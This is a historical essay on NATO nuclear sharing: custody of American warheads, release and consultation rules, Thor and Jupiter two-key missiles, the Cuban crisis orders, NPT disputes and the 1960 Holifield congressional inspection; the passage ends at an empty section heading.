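Senior officials disagreed about who had to approve the release of nuclear weapons. In June 1960 General Adolf Heusinger, West Germany's top soldier, said that SACEUR needed the Council's unanimous approval. His defense minister, Franz Josef Strauss, thought the President's authority would be enough, and admitted that the question "had deliberately been left somewhat vague", as Sayle (2020) records in *A nuclear education*. Norstad, then SACEUR, believed that the Council would decide once the President had released the weapons. He later said that in a war he would have spoken directly to the countries concerned. His successor, General Lyman Lemnitzer, when asked what he did with release requests during a 1966 exercise, said that he put them on the Secretary General's desk.

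The fourth step changes if the President has authorized a commander in advance to order nuclear use in certain circumstances, such as a surprise attack that kills the President or cuts his communications. The custodian follows the same procedure, authenticating the commander's order as he would the President's. But if that commander were SACEUR, the same man would request the weapons and authorize their use, so the separation of roles would protect only against the ally.

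The public record on delegation is thinner for Europe than for American air defense. Kristensen and colleagues rely on a 1961 congressional source for the President's power to delegate wartime use to SACEUR, but having that power is not evidence that a President used it. Michaels reports that in the early 1960s some people believed American commanders already had authority to use nuclear weapons if attacked, while others believed the Council held that authority.

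Two better-documented arrangements were narrower. In 1965 Canada agreed that the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, did not need Canadian authorization in certain emergencies, including a Soviet attack on North America or another NATO ally. This waived Canada's consent in advance but did not cover the President's. In the early 1980s, SACEUR had standing authority to disperse American cruise missiles from their British bases if a nuclear attack appeared imminent, but not to fire them.

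None of this establishes whether any SACEUR held standing authority to use weapons through allied forces, or under what conditions. Majnemer notes in *A Nuclear Veto?* (2025) that much of the relevant material on nuclear sharing is still classified.

### Consultation and the Nuclear Planning Group

For decades the allies asked for a say in the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the United States avoided committing itself. In April 1954 Dulles told the Council that Washington would consult its allies unless the delay would endanger their security. Under a draft of NATO's strategy that year, the decision to go to war would have carried full authority to use nuclear weapons. The allies removed every reference to that authority from the final text.

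The Athens Guidelines of May 1962 were the first agreed rules, and they tied consultation to the kind of attack. If the Soviet Union used nuclear weapons first, chances to consult would be "extremely limited". After a large conventional attack, the allies expected to consult. They made their firmest promise for the cases where a decision to use nuclear weapons was least likely. If conventional forces could not hold a smaller or more ambiguous attack, they agreed that nuclear use would be "subject to prior consultation" in the Council.

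Formal voting would have created its own problems. The strategist Klaus Knorr proposed in 1963 that five allies should decide by majority in wartime. Three non-nuclear allies could have outvoted the United States and Britain on the use of their own weapons, and neither country would have accepted that. Washington also rejected Secretary General Dirk Stikker's proposal for weighted votes.

By the mid-1960s NATO had also given up plans for a jointly controlled nuclear force. In December 1966 it created the Nuclear Planning Group, through which the non-nuclear allies could help shape nuclear policy. Sayle traces the idea to American officials, who had told the allies little in the 1950s about the weapons in NATO's own war plans and gradually concluded that the allies' ignorance caused much of the tension. McNamara decided to offer the allies "a nuclear education". The group's work was peacetime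 planning, and Michaels finds that it would have had no substantive part in a wartime decision.

In 1968 the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected: those on or from whose territory the weapons would be used, those providing the warheads, and those providing or manning the delivery systems. This raised the standing of host nations but did not give them a veto.

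That summer NATO's staff sent governments a questionnaire asking who would make the final decision and how. Only the United States declined to answer. The other members of the planning group accepted that the nuclear power would decide and that consultation need not produce unanimity. When Canadian and British representatives suggested that the Council might veto nuclear use after the President had released the weapons, the Americans objected strongly, arguing that an enemy could then paralyze NATO by destroying a single channel of consultation. A 1969 American position paper went further, concluding that Washington had no obligation to consult NATO even about a formal request from SACEUR until it had tentatively decided to grant the request.

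The American position had a sound military reason, and some allies partly shared it. West Germany wanted to influence any use of nuclear weapons on its territory, but it also saw advantages in leaving the decision to Washington, because it feared that a long debate would let the war destroy the country's interior. In the mid-1950s some in the Danish government worried that if voters knew Denmark had influence, they would press the government to refuse.

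### The ally's own veto

An ally had a more practical way to refuse, because it owned the aircraft and employed the crew. If its government told the squadron to stand down, nobody would fly the bomb even if the American custodian released it. Under NATO's decision of December 1957, the United States could therefore withhold the warheads, and each participating government could decide whether to let its forces use them.

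The American veto operated by default, since the weapon stayed locked up until an order arrived, while the allied veto required someone to act in time. The squadron would receive its orders from SACEUR, an international commander, and some Europeans feared that their units would obey him without waiting for their own governments. In 1967 West Germany proposed that Bonn should have to confirm any selective nuclear use by German forces under SACEUR's orders. Its 1968 agreement with Washington provided only for consultation.

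Several allies tried to secure their position by treaty or formal understanding. The terms below come from Michaels and Majnemer, and the last column is inferred from who held what.

| Ally | What the United States agreed | What the ally could do to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The President and Prime Minister would decide jointly on nuclear use by specified forces in Britain | Hold back British crews, or refuse help that American forces needed outside their bases |
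| Italy | From 1962, both governments had to agree before anyone used the weapons stored in Italy | Withhold the Italian key on Jupiter missiles, or hold back Italian crews |
| Canada | From 1963, both governments had to authorize use, with emergency exceptions from 1965 | Hold back Canadian units, except where it had already waived consent |
| West Germany | From 1968, limited consultation without a right of consent | Hold back German crews |
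| Norway | In 1960, only Norstad's assurance that commanders would seek approval where practicable before use on allied territory | Very little, since Norway did not store American weapons |

The Italian text contained the strongest promise, but outside the Jupiter force Italy had no physical key to enforce it. Britain considered demanding a key in 1983, when American cruise missiles were arriving. Ministers decided against it because the demand would imply that Britain had lost confidence in the United States, and Italy would have asked for the same. Britain relied instead on the joint decision and on where the missiles would be fired. They could technically be launched from inside their bases, but the preferred plan was to move them to firing areas outside, which would require British cooperation.

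All of these vetoes concern the ally's own participation, and the United States may be able to act without it. Italian aircraft would deliver the estimated 10 to 15 bombs stored at Ghedi in Italy, but American aircraft would deliver the 20 to 30 at Aviano. American aircraft would also deliver the bombs at Incirlik in Turkey, though Turkey doesn't allow the United States to base the necessary aircraft there permanently. Even where the ally's aircraft are assigned to deliver the bombs, the United States could withhold the bombs and bring in its own aircraft, or fly the bombs out. The host could close its airspace or obstruct the aircraft on the ground, but Majnemer doubts that every host would be willing or able to do this to the United States.

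Some host countries might well refuse to do their part. Majnemer points out that they are all some distance from NATO's front line, so they have more reason than Poland or the Baltic states to fear escalation. In one survey, most German and Dutch respondents opposed nuclear use even in response to a Russian nuclear strike. This suggests that consent would not be automatic, although answers given in peacetime are a poor guide to what a government would do under attack. German military guidelines from 2008 also prohibited soldiers from taking part in the use of nuclear weapons, but the 2018 revision reportedly dropped the prohibition.

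### NATO's statement and the President's power

NATO now describes the decision as collective. Its factsheet *NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2022) states that a nuclear mission can go ahead only after the Nuclear Planning Group gives "explicit political approval" and the US President and UK Prime Minister authorize it. The group includes every ally except France and works by consensus, so in principle any of 31 governments could stop a mission. This is close to the Council veto that the United States rejected in 1969. The factsheet's statement also omits the earlier qualification that consultation depended on time and circumstances.

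The statement does not limit the President's legal authority over American weapons. NATO owns no nuclear weapons and can't authorize anyone to launch one. If the planning group withheld approval and the President ordered American aircraft to use bombs stored in Europe, the custodians would receive an order that was valid under American law and would pass authentication. The factsheet is best read as a political commitment about how the alliance would conduct a NATO mission.

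Breaking that commitment could still deprive the United States of the allied crews, and of the refueling, reconnaissance and attacks on air defenses that other allies practice providing for nuclear missions. This might make a strike harder, but American forces could supply the same support themselves.

The sentence refers to the British Prime Minister, but Kristensen and colleagues see no clear reason why Britain would need to authorize the release of American weapons. The reference may be meant to cover missions with British weapons as well, although the surrounding passage concerns American bombs. It would also make sense for American weapons launched from British bases, where the older joint-decision agreement applied.

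### The dispute under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits a nuclear-weapon state from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly. Article II prohibits a non-nuclear-weapon state from receiving either. The treaty doesn't mention custody, nuclear sharing or allied aircraft, so the dispute is over whether NATO's arrangement amounts to a transfer.

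NATO argues that an ally has received neither a nuclear weapon nor control over one, because it can't use a bomb without an American release. In peacetime, the United States holds the weapons, and the ally has only an aircraft, a trained crew and a plan. Critics answer that the arrangement has to be judged by its purpose. The ally certifies aircraft and trains pilots in peacetime so that it can take over nuclear weapons in a war, and critics find this hard to reconcile with a treaty meant to stop non-nuclear states from acquiring them. According to a United Nations record of a 2024 preparatory meeting, one speaker argued that sharing ran counter to the treaty's "spirit and objectives".

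The negotiating history supports NATO's position. Alberque's *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (2017) showed that the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the two articles together so that the existing arrangements would be compatible with them. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to keep West Germany from gaining control of nuclear weapons. In 1966 it made clear that it did not object to NATO members consulting, planning and training together. The United States assured it that Washington would never give up its veto over the launch of American weapons, and that veto helped make the treaty possible.

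This history is a strong answer to Russia, because the Soviet Union helped write the treaty. It is a weaker answer to states that took no part in those talks and joined a treaty whose text does not include the understanding. NATO replies that the arrangements were well known when governments negotiated and ratified the treaty, and when they extended it indefinitely in 1995.

The planned wartime hand-over is harder to defend, because custody would then pass to the ally. According to doc.surf's entry *Nuclear sharing*, the American position is that the treaty would no longer be controlling in a war that turned nuclear. But NATO's plans allowed it to use nuclear weapons first, so an allied squadron might receive its bombs before anyone had exploded one. In that case, the American argument works only if the treaty lapses no later than the decision to use nuclear weapons. Critics can reasonably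 object that a ban on transfer is of little use if the parties may spend years preparing to ignore it in the war for which they want the weapons.

Russia has repeatedly accused the United States and its allies of violating both articles. But when Putin announced in March 2023 that Russia would station nuclear weapons in Belarus, he cited NATO's practice as a precedent and said that Russia would do the same "without violating our obligations". This contradicts Russia's accusation, because if NATO's arrangement is a breach, a similar Russian one is too. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2023) condemned both deployments and called on the treaty's members to vote at their next review conference on declaring nuclear sharing inadmissible.

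That conference met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026. On 30 April Assistant Secretary General Boris Ruge told the conference that NATO's arrangements predated the treaty and had "always been fully consistent" with it (NATO, 2026). China, Russia and countries of the Global South have criticized the American guarantees to allies, as van Hooft (2026) notes in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes*. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that several states criticized both the existing deployments and possible new sharing arrangements. Western European governments defended their policies as compatible with the treaty's text, which did not answer the complaint that those policies violated its spirit.

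The draft outcome document only acknowledged the disagreement. Its first revision noted "ongoing discussion" about "longstanding and evolving" arrangements and encouraged dialogue on Articles I and II, wording that the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* described as highly contentious. Sethi and Samudra (2026) found that later drafts shortened the passage and then deleted it. The conference still failed to agree on a document, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on wording about Iran's nuclear program. The next review conference is due in 2031.

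## Missiles that needed two keys

The Thor and the Jupiter were American ballistic missiles with a range of about 1,500 miles. They could not reach the Soviet Union from the United States, so the United States had to base them in allied countries. Twigge and Scott (2000), in *The Other Other Missiles of October*, count 60 Thors in Britain, 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey by 1962. Each Thor warhead had a yield of 1.44 megatons, roughly a hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

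The first British plan for the Thor would have kept the warheads in central storage until the international situation worsened. Planners then worked out how long it would take to get a missile ready:

| Where the warhead was | Time to make the missile operational |
|---|---|
| In storage at the Lakenheath air base | 57 hours |
| In storage at the Thor force's main bases | 24 hours |
| On the missile | 15 minutes |

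British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. Getting the missiles ready would have taken more than 48 hours if the warheads were stored at Lakenheath, and the full 24 if they were stored at the main bases. One British assessment concluded that a Thor missile without its warhead already fitted would be "largely valueless". Senator Stuart Symington threatened to complain to Congress about the slow response, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) also wanted the warheads mounted. The British government hesitated, partly because of a remote risk that lightning would set off a warhead.

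Sources disagree about when crews began fitting the warheads to the missiles. Twigge and Scott date the decision to do so to May 1960, while the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) records that the warheads reached England in October 1958 and were on the missiles in 1959. Crews may have fitted some warheads before this became general policy.

The Defense Department had ruled out withholding an arming plug because it would be too slow, so the American custodian controlled a step in the launch instead of a piece of the weapon.

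### How Britain came to have a key

American officials first sounded out Britain about basing missiles there in July 1956. Eisenhower and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan agreed on the idea in Bermuda in March 1957, and the two governments signed the Thor agreement on 22 February 1958. The agreement made any launch "a matter for joint decision by the two governments".

The two keys were partly a British idea. The opposition Labour Party was attacking the government for having little knowledge of, or control over, American nuclear operations in Britain. Ministers therefore asked for a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over any later missiles on American bases. The two-key procedure first appeared in a draft technical agreement of late January 1958. Physical control mattered most where Americans might man the missiles, because Britain could not then prevent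 a launch by withholding its own crews. One draft would have let the US Air Force man the first squadron if British training was late, and Macmillan asked Eisenhower to remove that provision.

The RAF eventually manned all the squadrons. According to Kirtland Air Force Base, there were 20, each with three missiles, grouped around four main bases in eastern and northern England. The first squadron became operational at Feltwell in June 1959. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American detachment there kept custody of the warheads and maintained them, handled American orders for their release, ran the American communications, and trained the British.

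Turkey agreed to take its 15 Jupiters on 28 October 1959, according to Chang and Kornbluh (1998). US Air Force crews had to man the first Turkish launch positions. The Jupiters in both Italy and Turkey came under SACEUR, but the Thors stayed outside NATO's command. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American long-range bombers and missiles, issued the American orders for the Thors.

### A Thor launch

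An order to launch a Thor had to arrive by two routes. Strategic Air Command would send one order through its 7th Air Division to the Americans with the squadron, and the Air Ministry in London would send another through RAF Bomber Command to the British crew. A forged order in one system would not have been enough to launch a missile, because the officer with the other key would have received nothing.

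A former RAF launch control officer told Twigge and Scott that the countdown had five phases and took about 15 minutes:

1. The crew checked the equipment and target data and started the countdown.
2. They drew back the missile's shelter, raised the missile upright and entered the target data.
3. They loaded the fuel and checked the target data and valves again.
4. They switched the missile to its own power supply and topped up the liquid oxygen if necessary.
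5. Once authenticated launch codes had arrived, the officers turned their keys and the engine started.

The crew could pause with the missile upright but unfueled, eight minutes from launch, or fully fueled, two minutes from launch. They could hold a fueled missile for only about two hours before the liquid oxygen froze some of its components. The missile then needed six hours to recover, so the RAF could have kept only about 15 of the 60 missiles two minutes from launch at any one time.

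The launch control panel took two keys, one held by the RAF launch control officer and the other by an American authentication officer. The American key normally stayed in a safe, but American officers wore theirs around their necks during the Cuban missile crisis. Time magazine described newspaper photographs of a US Air Force major wearing his keys and of the switch they operated, which was marked "War" and "Peace". The photographs were meant to reassure the public.

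According to Twigge and Scott, the British key began the launch and the American key armed the warhead. If the British officer refused, the missile would not launch. Only one American took part in the launch procedure, and he could not have run the countdown without the crew. Twigge and Scott therefore find it virtually inconceivable that the United States could have overridden a British refusal.

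If the American refused, the warhead stayed unarmed, but it is less clear whether the crew could still have launched the missile. The Defense Department's history describes both keys as necessary for a launch. But if the American key only armed the warhead, a crew acting alone might have been able to launch a missile that would not explode. The Soviet Union could not have known the warhead was unarmed while the missile was in flight, and might have retaliated before it landed.

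The keys mattered more than a bomber's release order because nobody could recall a missile once it was launched. In August 1959 the RAF's vice chief of staff said he expected that bombers could take off and wait for orders while the Thors stood at eight minutes' readiness. The decision not to recall the bombers would also commit the missiles, so political leaders had to make their final choice before the officers turned their keys.

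### Did one key amount to custody?

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, put the objection to Secretary of State Christian Herter in May 1960. He said the warhead was now part of a weapon that another country operated, and "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". If holding one key gave the United States exclusive custody, he argued, the ally could claim exclusive custody by holding the other. He thought this was joint control and fell short of what Congress had intended.

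The Defense Department still maintained that it had full possession of the warhead because its custodian had overriding control of the launch. It added that several earlier steps in the countdown required the American detachment's knowledge and participation.

The word "overriding" is hard to justify from the keys, because either officer could prevent a nuclear strike and neither could carry one out alone. If a veto counts as possession, Anderson was right that both sides had it. The Department had a better argument in the duties that only the Americans had, which were maintaining the warhead and keeping custody of it under the agreement. But the Department itself had based possession at the final moment on the agreement and control of the launch. Since the agreement was a promise, the key was the only physical barrier.

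The Department's own history comes close to Anderson's view, describing American custody, once the warheads were on the missiles, as having "hung by the thin thread" of one key. The phrase appears in quotation marks without attribution, and the preface disclaims any official opinion. Still, the description is striking in an internal account, written when the Department no longer had to defend the missiles to Congress.

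The lock also had faults. In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force began correcting the fault on every missile, and both governments played the incident down. Britain later learned that a particular combination of accidents could once have launched many American missiles simultaneously. Another former launch control officer recalled that thinking up ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently to find weaknesses that could be fixed.

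Twigge and Scott conclude that the accidental-launch problems had probably been solved by October 1962, but that British crews might still have been able to arm their missiles without American consent. They find no suggestion that any crew considered it. The accident fits poorly with the Department's definition of custody, which required an act of force before anyone could obtain a weapon without authorization. The officer had not taken the warhead anywhere, but he had removed the main American safeguard against its use without force and without meaning to.

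### A key on a surrounded site

The weakness of a single key is clearest if the allied troops around the site turn against the custodian. Their crew knows how to launch the missile, the warhead is mounted, and the target data is available. To use the missile, they need the American's key or a way to bypass the lock. They can threaten him, take the key, or have technicians work on the panel their own crew operates every day.

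Attackers who overpower the man beside the missile gain nothing if the arming plug is in another building, and the custodians there may have time to remove or destroy it. The attackers would then have to recover or replace the plug to arm the weapon. A custodian could throw away his launch key too, but the attackers would still have the lock, and the time and equipment to defeat it. They would also still need the plug if they took the warhead off the missile, whereas they would no longer need the launch key.

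The plug adds real protection only if attackers take longer to reach it than to reach the weapon. If the same few Americans keep it inside the same fence, troops who capture the site will probably capture the plug as well. Storing it farther away would delay a genuine launch. The Thor and Jupiter had to be ready within minutes, so the Americans could not have kept the plug at a distance.

The American veto was also weaker than the British one because it depended on fewer people. Britain's consent required a whole crew to do its work, and an outsider would have struggled to replace or coerce them all. Only one American stood between the crew and an armed warhead. The rest of his detachment could protect him, but they had no second device to stop the launch.

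### Orders for the Jupiter custodians, October 1962

The Kennedy administration had doubts about the Jupiters before the Cuban missile crisis. In 1961 its study groups considered adding a coded lock or another launch-enabling device to the missile, and studied ways to destroy weapons abroad before anyone could capture them. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an American attack there might have brought a Soviet reprisal against the Jupiters in Turkey.

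On 21 October the Joint Chiefs of Staff received a memorandum from the Deputy Secretary of Defense. According to the summary in the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*, Kennedy wanted to be sure that nobody would fire the Jupiters in Turkey and Italy without his authorization, even after a nuclear or non-nuclear Soviet attack on the missile units. The Chiefs replied that they opposed any further steps.

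Kennedy raised the matter again the next day with Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense. History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out* quotes their conversation, which appears to come from the meeting recorded in the Miller Center's *Meeting of Berlin Group on Crisis Planning*. Nitze said that the Chiefs had already issued the necessary instructions and thought a new order would compromise them. He added that the Chiefs expected a Soviet attack on NATO to require the immediate execution of the European Defense Plan. Kennedy asked what the plan was, and Nitze told him it was nuclear war.

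Nitze insisted that no missile could be launched without a presidential order, but Kennedy still feared that the men at the sites would mistake a limited reprisal for an attack on the United States and fire. He told Nitze to send the instruction again.

That afternoon, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara passed the order to the Joint Chiefs. According to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 22*, the President wanted the US commander in Europe to make sure the Jupiter warheads were not released if the missiles came under attack. If the warheads were "in danger of being taken by our angry allies", the Americans were to destroy them.

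These notes are the closest official record of the decision, but they are not verbatim. Someone took them by hand from the meeting transcripts in 1976, and they were typed up in 1993. They refer to a message to the US commander in Europe. The History News Network article quotes the text that General Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, sent him. The message prohibited any launch without specific presidential authorization. If an attack came, the custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable the weapons if any attempt is made to fire them".

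McNamara's version would have let a custodian destroy a warhead as soon as an ally seemed about to seize it. But under the message, he had to see an attempt to fire, by which time he might have had only minutes left. The message also allowed him to disable a weapon instead of destroying it, which would have been quicker if he could do it safely.

The orders addressed two dangers, and the American key could help with only one of them. If Soviet bombs fell on a Turkish base, the American and Turkish officers might both have believed that general war had begun and turned their keys. Only clear orders to the American could prevent that. The instruction to destroy the weapons was meant for the other danger, an ally trying to fire without American consent. The American key was supposed to stop that, but Kennedy and McNamara evidently did not want to rely on the key during an attack.

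The first instruction also made the second danger worse. If a Turkish commander's base had just been bombed, the Americans would have refused to let him fire back, and his anger at this was probably the kind McNamara had in mind. A custodian would then have had to recognize the attempt, reach the weapon and disable it while surrounded by the people he was trying to stop. Withholding the arming plug beforehand would have spared him most of that work.

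Washington may not have expected Turkey or Italy to seize the missiles. The Joint Chiefs considered the existing orders sufficient, and Nitze thought the custodians were thoroughly trained not to fire. Sending an order for an unlikely emergency also took little effort. But Twigge and Scott find that, at the height of the crisis, senior American officials, including Kennedy, worried greatly about unauthorized use of the Turkish Jupiters.

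Another limit of the American key was that it could prevent a nuclear strike but could not stop the RAF from preparing for one. On 27 October, after the chief of the air staff told him to be on the alert, the head of Bomber Command, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, raised his force's readiness. During the crisis, 59 of the 60 Thor missiles in Britain were 15 minutes from launch. Cross apparently raised readiness without consulting the Americans, though he knew the 7th Air Division would notice and report it. There is no sign that senior officials in Washington knew. Moscow might have read the preparations as a sign of attack.

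Even the British Prime Minister's office was unsure about the arrangements in other countries. On 28 October Macmillan's private secretary asked the White House whether Turks or Americans manned the missiles in Turkey. He assumed the warheads were "under the key of the cupboard", as if they were still in storage.

The two-key missiles did not last long. Evidence in Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis* shows that Kennedy privately gave a hedged promise on 27 October to withdraw the Jupiters from Turkey. According to the National Security Archive, the United States also removed the Jupiters in Italy to make the bargain less conspicuous. Britain had decided in July 1962 to give up the Thors, which it considered expensive and too vulnerable to survive a Soviet first strike. The last Thors left service in August 1963, still without coded locks.

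## Armed alert aircraft and the 1960 congressional inspection

Quick Reaction Alert (QRA) meant keeping aircraft or missiles armed and ready to launch within about 15 minutes, so that a surprise attack would not destroy them all on the ground. Thor crews could meet that deadline with an American holding a key at the launch panel, but a fighter-bomber had no launch panel. Once the bomb was loaded and the engine was running, the pilot could take off without any further action by the Americans.

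In January 1960 General Norstad, then SACEUR, decided to put NATO's nuclear strike forces on this alert, with complete nuclear weapons aboard allied aircraft. He authorized two aircraft per squadron for the allies he believed were capable of maintaining the alert, and the procedures took effect in July. For part of the period between January and July, the plan for the aircraft was formally still a proposal before the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The plan prohibited any flight until a release order arrived.

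The Defense Department reasoned that the whole purpose of the NATO stockpile was to let allies use the weapons in time, so a well-trained allied unit should be about as ready as an American one. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), which reposts commentary on declassified records, describes the same reasoning in an official paper: wide dispersal, quick reaction and good maintenance made it "necessary" to mount weapons on foreign alert aircraft. But any real custody would inevitably make an allied crew slower than an American one.

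The table compares the barriers to unauthorized use before and after loading.

| Barrier | Bomb in the storage site | Bomb on an alert aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the aircraft | Someone had to move the bomb and load it | None |
| Restricted access | Americans decided who could enter | The aircrew had to be able to reach the aircraft |
| American personnel | A detachment controlling the site | A custodian at the aircraft |
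| Withheld component | Possible for many weapons | Often impractical in 15 minutes |
| Release order | The Americans would not hand over the bomb without one | The pilot was not to take off without one |

On the alert pad, a disobedient pilot could start his engine, and the American guard had to stop him. The guard could try to block the aircraft or shoot at it, but he had only moments to decide whether the pilot was disobeying orders or answering a real alarm.

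The ally's own discipline was still a real safeguard. A pilot who took off alone with a nuclear bomb would have defied his commanders and might have started a war. But custody was supposed to protect the weapon even if that discipline failed or the commanders themselves ordered the takeoff.

### When did the United States lose custody?

The argument in Congress began over a plan to supply Britain with the Genie nuclear rocket for the Royal Air Force's Lightning interceptors. The State Department's legal adviser defended the plan in a letter to Senator Anderson in January 1960. Interceptors have to be in the air before enemy bombers arrive, so the plan allowed them to take off armed once the US commander in Europe had confirmed a state of maximum readiness. They would do so on the President's authority, but possibly before war had started.

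The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took this up in a closed hearing on 2 February. It mainly asked whether the President could give up physical control of a weapon before an enemy had actually fired on allied forces or bombed allied territory. It also asked how far the United States still possessed a weapon attached to an ally's aircraft. Livingston Merchant, testifying for the State Department, stressed that Britain was responsible for its own air defense, including the protection of American forces there. A State Department official later wrote that Merchant's testimony had "blurred as much as possible" the difference between actual hostilities and readiness to meet a surprise attack.

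Three positions emerged over the next few months.

Anderson's position was the strictest. He thought that loading an American weapon onto an allied aircraft, as with the two-key missiles, left the United States with only joint custody, which required a change in the law. He proposed a bill that would have openly recognized joint possession and made the arrangements subject to Congress's approval. It would also have let the Defense Department transfer weapons to allies after war broke out or the President publicly declared a national emergency.

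Representative Chet Holifield, the committee's acting chairman at the hearing, was more lenient about aircraft on the ground. He accepted that custody of a loaded aircraft was almost equal to having a soldier guard a storage bunker. But he had no doubt that "after the wheels are up", the President had no constitutional authority to release possession of the weapon in that way before hostilities.

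The State and Defense Departments maintained that American custody continued even in the air, as long as the interceptor flew under carefully screened rules of engagement. The State Department added that the President had constitutional authority to allow the weapons into the air when an enemy attack was imminent.

The working definition of custody, which required that taking a weapon involve "an act of force", gives some support to Holifield on the first point. If an alert custodian beside the aircraft was prepared to stop it, an unauthorized pilot would probably have had to force his way past. But the pilot was supposed to be near the aircraft, and if the custodian hesitated, the pilot could take off without using force against anyone. Anderson was therefore right that loading changed the kind of control the United States had. His term "joint custody" may overstate the ally's share, since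 the ally's crew had no right to use the bomb without a release.

Once an armed aircraft is in the air, no American on the ground can make the pilot use force to keep the weapon. Rules of engagement limit when he may fire, but they do not physically prevent him from firing. The Departments' position therefore does not meet the definition the Defense Department used.

They could have made the better argument that the President had authorized the take-off. The definition of custody prohibits only unauthorized access, so a lawful release ends custody without violating it. Holifield's question would still have remained, whether the President could lawfully release a weapon before the enemy attacked. No custodian could have settled that, because it concerns the President's own powers.

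The airborne case remained hypothetical. The Defense Department had not put the plan into effect, and the Genie program, which the committee had asked the department in late 1959 to delay, ran out of money in the summer of 1960. By then, allied aircraft on the ground routinely carried bombs.

### The Holifield inspection

In November and December 1960 Holifield led a subcommittee to more than 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Senator Wallace Bennett and Representatives Wayne Aspinall, Craig Hosmer and Jack Westland went with him, as did John Graham of the AEC. Consultants from the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore helped prepare the report, which all five members of the subcommittee endorsed. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) sent Kennedy a summary on 15 February 1961, with a letter warning of unauthorized use and accidental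 detonation under the "fictional" custody system then in use.

Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist advising the committee, later recalled seeing armed alert aircraft at a base in Germany with a single young American soldier guarding them. Agnew asked him what he would do if someone tried to take off, and whether he would shoot at the pilot or the bomb. Nobody had told the soldier what to do. This is one man's memory of one base, recounted long afterwards, but it points to a weakness that the written rules do not mention, which is that a guard who doesn't know whether he may shoot is unlikely to stop a pilot from taking off.

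In September 1962, Holifield gave his impression of the custody arrangements to General Lemnitzer, the incoming SACEUR, in a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962). He said the United States had kept technical custody, but for all practical purposes the weapons had passed to friendly nations, leaving "just a token custody on our part". He worried most about countries with unstable governments or strong Communist infiltration, where saboteurs might reach the weapons or rebellious officers might seize them in what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". At one base, the inspectors had found staff relying on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris.

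Holifield had evidently moved toward Anderson's position. In February 1960 he compared a loaded aircraft on the ground to a guarded bunker, and a year later he told the President that custody was fictional. The Defense Department had not changed its definitions in the meantime, but Holifield had visited the bases, and the alert had gone from a plan to a daily practice.

The subcommittee's legal findings went further than its doubts about the guards:

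- There was serious doubt whether the limited American possession of weapons on alert met section 92 of the Atomic Energy Act, which prohibited foreign possession.
- Loading complete weapons contradicted the Defense Department's 1958 assurance to Congress about separate nuclear components.
- The executive branch had used numerous secret international arrangements, without Congress's approval, to do what the Act intended formal cooperation agreements to do.
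- The Defense Department had failed to keep the committee informed. Norstad's decision of January 1960 should have come to its attention at the time, or at least before the procedures took effect in July.

What the inspectors saw supported the third finding well. Officials treated a cooperation agreement as necessary before an allied unit became operational only if the unit flew fighter-bombers, and even then only for the last two weeks of training. The agreements that Congress could reject therefore had little effect on whether an allied unit was equipped, trained and given a place in the war plan.

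The committee had expected trouble of this kind. Ramey wrote in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the committee had received no official information about the two-key missiles until it asked. He added that "fictions" about custody had developed between the AEC and the Defense Department, and that the committee's staff was to study whether the same fictions now applied to the allies. By 1960 the American detachments were in much the same position toward allied crews as the AEC's custodians had been toward American bomber crews.

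### The subcommittee's proposals

The subcommittee wanted Congress to debate the law openly if the executive branch meant to continue the alert. It also wanted the basic rules on custody written into agreements between governments, which Congress could review, instead of into the technical arrangements between armed services. Classified details could go to the committee in closed session.

The State Department's appraisal of the report (Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters, 1961) also lists the practical proposals. At least two American guards should accompany every weapon in transit, in addition to any guards the host provided. The detachments should have their own vehicles to evacuate warheads in an emergency and a means of destroying them. Separate American and NATO communications networks would reduce the danger that political indecision could change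 the signals in a crisis. Allied crews needed manuals in their own languages, and the United States needed more specialists to deal with accidents.

Most of these measures would have made the custodians less dependent on their hosts. For example, a detachment that had to borrow a truck from the allied squadron could not have evacuated the bombs if that squadron had become the threat. The subcommittee also recommended a coded lock on every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. Holifield later recalled that Agnew had raised the idea on the trip.

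The subcommittee set out six ways of organizing custody:

1. The United States could possess and hold the weapons in a completely American system.
2. It could go back to keeping the warhead or its nuclear component apart from the aircraft or missile, as Congress had understood in 1958.
3. It could continue the existing "fictional" custody, with elements of joint possession.
4. It could openly share possession of alert weapons with NATO, through multinational task forces.
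5. It could transfer the weapons, or control over them, to an independent NATO force.
6. It could transfer them to individual allies on different terms.

The first two would have restored custody but left the weapons less ready, while the last three would have given up exclusive American possession. The third kept the weapons ready and avoided a vote in Congress, which helps explain why officials preferred it.

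The State Department's unsympathetic appraisal said that the members "found what many of them hoped to find" and seemed to assume that only Britain could be a reliable partner. This criticism has some merit, since the committee had objected to the alert arrangements before it left Washington and wanted more power over them. But the main facts did not depend on the members' opinions. Defense officials did not deny that complete weapons were aboard allied aircraft, and the disagreement was over what to call it.

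### Design or drift?

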